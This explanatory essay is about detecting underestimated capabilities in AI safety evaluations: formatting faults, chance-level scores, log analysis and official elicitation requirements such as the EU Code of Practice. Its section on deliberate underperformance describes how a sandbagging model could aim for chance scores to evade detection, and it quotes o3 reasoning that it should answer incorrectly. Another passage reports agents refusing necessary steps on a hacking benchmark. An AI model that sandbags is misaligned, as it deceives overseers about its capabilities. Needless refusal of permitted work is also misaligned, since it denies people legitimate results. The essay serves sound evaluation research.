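The first check goes further than current guidance. In its guide, the International Network tells evaluators to keep complete logs and to record the model version, provider, code version, prompt template and scoring settings. Another team can usually use this information to reconstruct the prompt as text, but may still not know which tokens the model received, because a server can apply a different chat template or add the start token twice.

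The guide does warn about wrong chat templates and other server faults. To detect them, it advises evaluators to compare their results on the exploratory questions with published scores. But it recommends only two to five exploratory questions. If a model's true score is 50%, its score on five questions has a standard error of 22 points, so the comparison would reveal only a complete breakdown. With 400 questions from an ordinary benchmark, the standard error would be 2.5 points. For an unreleased model, the evaluator would need the developer's scores for comparison.

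Averaging scores over several templates gives a fairer ranking on a leaderboard. For a safety decision, the score with the best template is more relevant, because somebody who wants to misuse a model can keep whichever prompt works best, as long as the evaluator confirms that score on new questions to rule out luck. The International Network's guide supports adapting the prompt to the model when the aim is to find out what the model can do, because a poor prompt reveals little about that. It says the grading should stay the same for every model.

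Evaluators need enough easy questions to notice formatting faults. If a fault makes 5% of replies unreadable, the chance that it affects none of 60 easy questions is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. It takes about 300 questions to be equally sure of noticing a fault that affects 1% of replies. The easy questions should also be as similar as possible to those in the real test. For a test of hazardous biology, harmless biology questions that require equally long replies would be a better control than questions about capital cities.

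### Scores below chance and at chance

On a multiple-choice test, the guessing rate provides another check. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the scoring program counts unreadable replies as wrong. A model that guesses every answer will score 25% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000), or 1.4 points. Ignorance alone can't explain a score of 15%, which is about seven standard errors below the guessing rate. The most likely cause is a fault in the test, unless the wrong options are popular misconceptions that attract the model.

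The number of readable replies helps to narrow down the cause. These three invented models all score 15%:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable replies | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Correct replies | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Accuracy on readable replies | 50% | 25% | 15% |

Model 1 clearly knows some of the answers, despite its score of 15%. Model 2 did no better than guessing when its replies were readable, but what it knew about the other 400 questions is unknown. Model 3 gave a readable reply every time and still did worse than guessing. The program may be matching letters to the wrong options, the answer key may be wrong, or the model may be recognizing the correct answers and avoiding them.

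A score of 25% looks less suspicious, but it doesn't show that the model knows nothing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k) / 4.

The 95% confidence interval for a score of 25% on 1,000 questions has an upper limit of 27.7%, which corresponds to a k of 3.6%, so the model would know at most about 36 of the answers. But this calculation assumes that the model selects the correct option whenever it knows the answer. If the correct letters are evenly distributed, a model that always answers "A" will score about 25% no matter how much it knows.

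GPT-NeoX-20B scored near chance on easy science questions when it had to answer with letters, though it could answer most of them in the cloze format. An evaluator who used such questions as a control would have seen that the model couldn't answer with letters, and that a score of 25% on hazardous questions in the same format would be no evidence of what it knew.

### Reading failed runs

Agent tasks usually have no guessing rate, so evaluators depend more on comparing tasks and reading logs. METR expects an agent's success rate to approach 100% as tasks get easier. If an agent often fails at relatively easy tasks, the evaluator should suspect the setup.

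Kirgis and colleagues applied a similar idea to τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They started with tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which better agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then had language models read the logs, without seeing the grades, and judge whether each result deserved a pass. Finally, they checked every question by hand.

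Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine were inconsistent with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Kirgis and colleagues had results for 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, so the average on the faulty tasks must have been about 1.6%.

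This is strong evidence that the original scores were too low, especially since another team had independently found many of the same faults. The 40.0% is a less certain estimate of what the models can do, because the faulty tasks were removed rather than repaired, and the models might have failed the repaired versions too. The search also started from failures, so it was less likely to find tasks that accept wrong answers.

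People can't read every log in a large evaluation, and simple searches miss a lot. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, give an example from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some of the failed runs. In several, the agent had called a necessary step too dangerous or stopped halfway through the task. They then searched all the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways.

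They replaced the search with a language model that assigned each run to one of four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal after which the agent still made progress, avoidance of the task without an open refusal, or a persistent refusal. This model can also make errors, and it sometimes started continuing the hacking task instead of grading it. Dubois and colleagues advise making the model quote the passage that supports its judgment, because such models sometimes report things that aren't in the log. They also recommend comparing its judgments with human ones, including on runs it didn't flag, since only those can show how much it misses.

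Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that this only moves the problem from one unreliable model to another, and that the money might be better spent on more test runs. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely reveals more than additional runs would. Their reply is convincing for formatting faults that affect every run, since more runs would only repeat the same wrong score, but less convincing for rare faults, which a small sample of logs can easily miss.

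Evaluators are more likely to find problems if they choose which logs to read. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, runs that barely failed, tasks whose results varied widely between attempts, and easier tasks that a model failed despite solving harder ones. They also suggest reading successful runs that finished suspiciously fast, because the agent may have found a shortcut.

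### Deliberate underperformance

A model that underperforms on purpose could pass all six checks by following the format, answering the easy questions correctly, and giving plausible wrong answers to the dangerous ones under every template. It might avoid the correct option so often that it scored below the 25% guessing rate, like Model 3 in the example, but a more careful model would aim for 25% so that it appeared to be guessing.

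In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that the best models of the time could deliberately underperform. Kirgis and colleagues have since quoted a log from a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and wrote in its reasoning, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Reading logs can therefore reveal deliberate underperformance when a model writes down its intention, but a log without such a statement doesn't rule it out.

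Evaluators therefore need other evidence, which they can seek by training the model on correct solutions to similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. Goemans and colleagues expect such training to work against a model that hides its abilities, unless those abilities have suddenly grown much greater. To detect sudden growth, they suggest tracking how performance increases with size within the same model family. But the training can also fail if the solutions don't suit the model's way of working, or if the model doesn't apply what it learned to new tasks. Even a higher score doesn't prove that the model was hiding its abilities, because the training may have taught it something new.

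METR proposes testing the protocol on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to behave as if it were less capable unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers put the model through the whole procedure without the password. If the elicitation works, the model should score as high as it does with the password. METR considers this test useful but did not require it. Success would be only limited evidence that the protocol works on a model that learned to hide its abilities in some other way.

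### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, wrote a template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to create an unacceptable risk. The argument relies on the model failing a set of hacking tasks, so it needs a separate claim that the testers did not underestimate the model.

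The template divides that claim in two. The developer must show that the testers tried hard enough and that the model did not underperform on purpose. To support the first part, evaluators should keep improving the prompts, training and agent software on practice tasks "until no spurious failures are observed" and further work brings little improvement. METR's guidelines set the same condition for spurious failures but let evaluators stop working on other classes of failure after addressing the five most important causes, even if new types keep appearing. An independent reviewer should also receive transcripts of individual runs and a report on the elicitation.

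The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough if the concern is an amateur, but a capable attacker calls for the best available methods, including tools and further training. Even those may underestimate the model's capability, because a government could use a secret collection of software vulnerabilities to train the model better than the evaluators can. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds to allow for this.

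The stopping rule works well for agents, whose failures leave a record that people can read. It is weaker for multiple-choice tests with label scoring. The program records a letter for every question, so there are no strange replies to notice, and an evaluator could truthfully report seeing no spurious failures even if some occurred. Such tests would also need easy control questions and a second scoring method.

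The template is a research proposal without legal force. It suggests that developers could give evidence of sufficient elicitation by showing that they followed outside guidelines, such as METR's.

### What official texts require

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), or they can show by other suitable means that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the overview, the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model.

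Few companies fall under the part of the Code that deals with severe risks. The Code's drafters say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

Appendix 3.2 contains the main requirement on elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes it as requiring signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, as well as the model's expected use. Examples include training the model further and changing its prompts, tools, agent software or amount of computation.

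The *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines "state of the art", elicitation and deception broadly. "State of the art" means the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. Elicitation is technical work that makes it possible to measure "the full range" of what a model can probably do. Deception includes a model underperforming when it notices a test. A false low score caused by the wrong chat template would therefore conflict with the Code's purpose, even though the glossary doesn't mention chat templates.

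The glossary also requires evaluations to be "free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine the results". Companies may show this by repeating tests under different conditions, varying the strength of the prompts, inspecting the model's outputs in detail, or providing other evidence. They must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Code does not specify that this description must include the exact tokens or the extraction program.

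Signatories also have to let independent evaluators test their models. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption relies partly on comparing benchmark performance, so a formatting fault that lowers a new model's scores could make it look more like the older, safer one.

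In the United States, the guidance is voluntary for developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST describes its contents as "preliminary best practices".

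The International Network's guide from July 2026 builds on this draft, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". Of these official texts, the guide deals most directly with formatting. It tells evaluators to adjust the formatting to the model's expected format, check failed runs for formatting errors and subtle refusals, and document whether the model's safeguards were on. All of this is legally non-binding advice to outside evaluators.

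The guide also excludes tests of agents, in which formatting faults are hardest to predict. It covers automatically graded questions and says that many of its practices apply to agent tests too, but for those tests it refers evaluators to other documents, including METR's 2024 example protocol (version 0.1).
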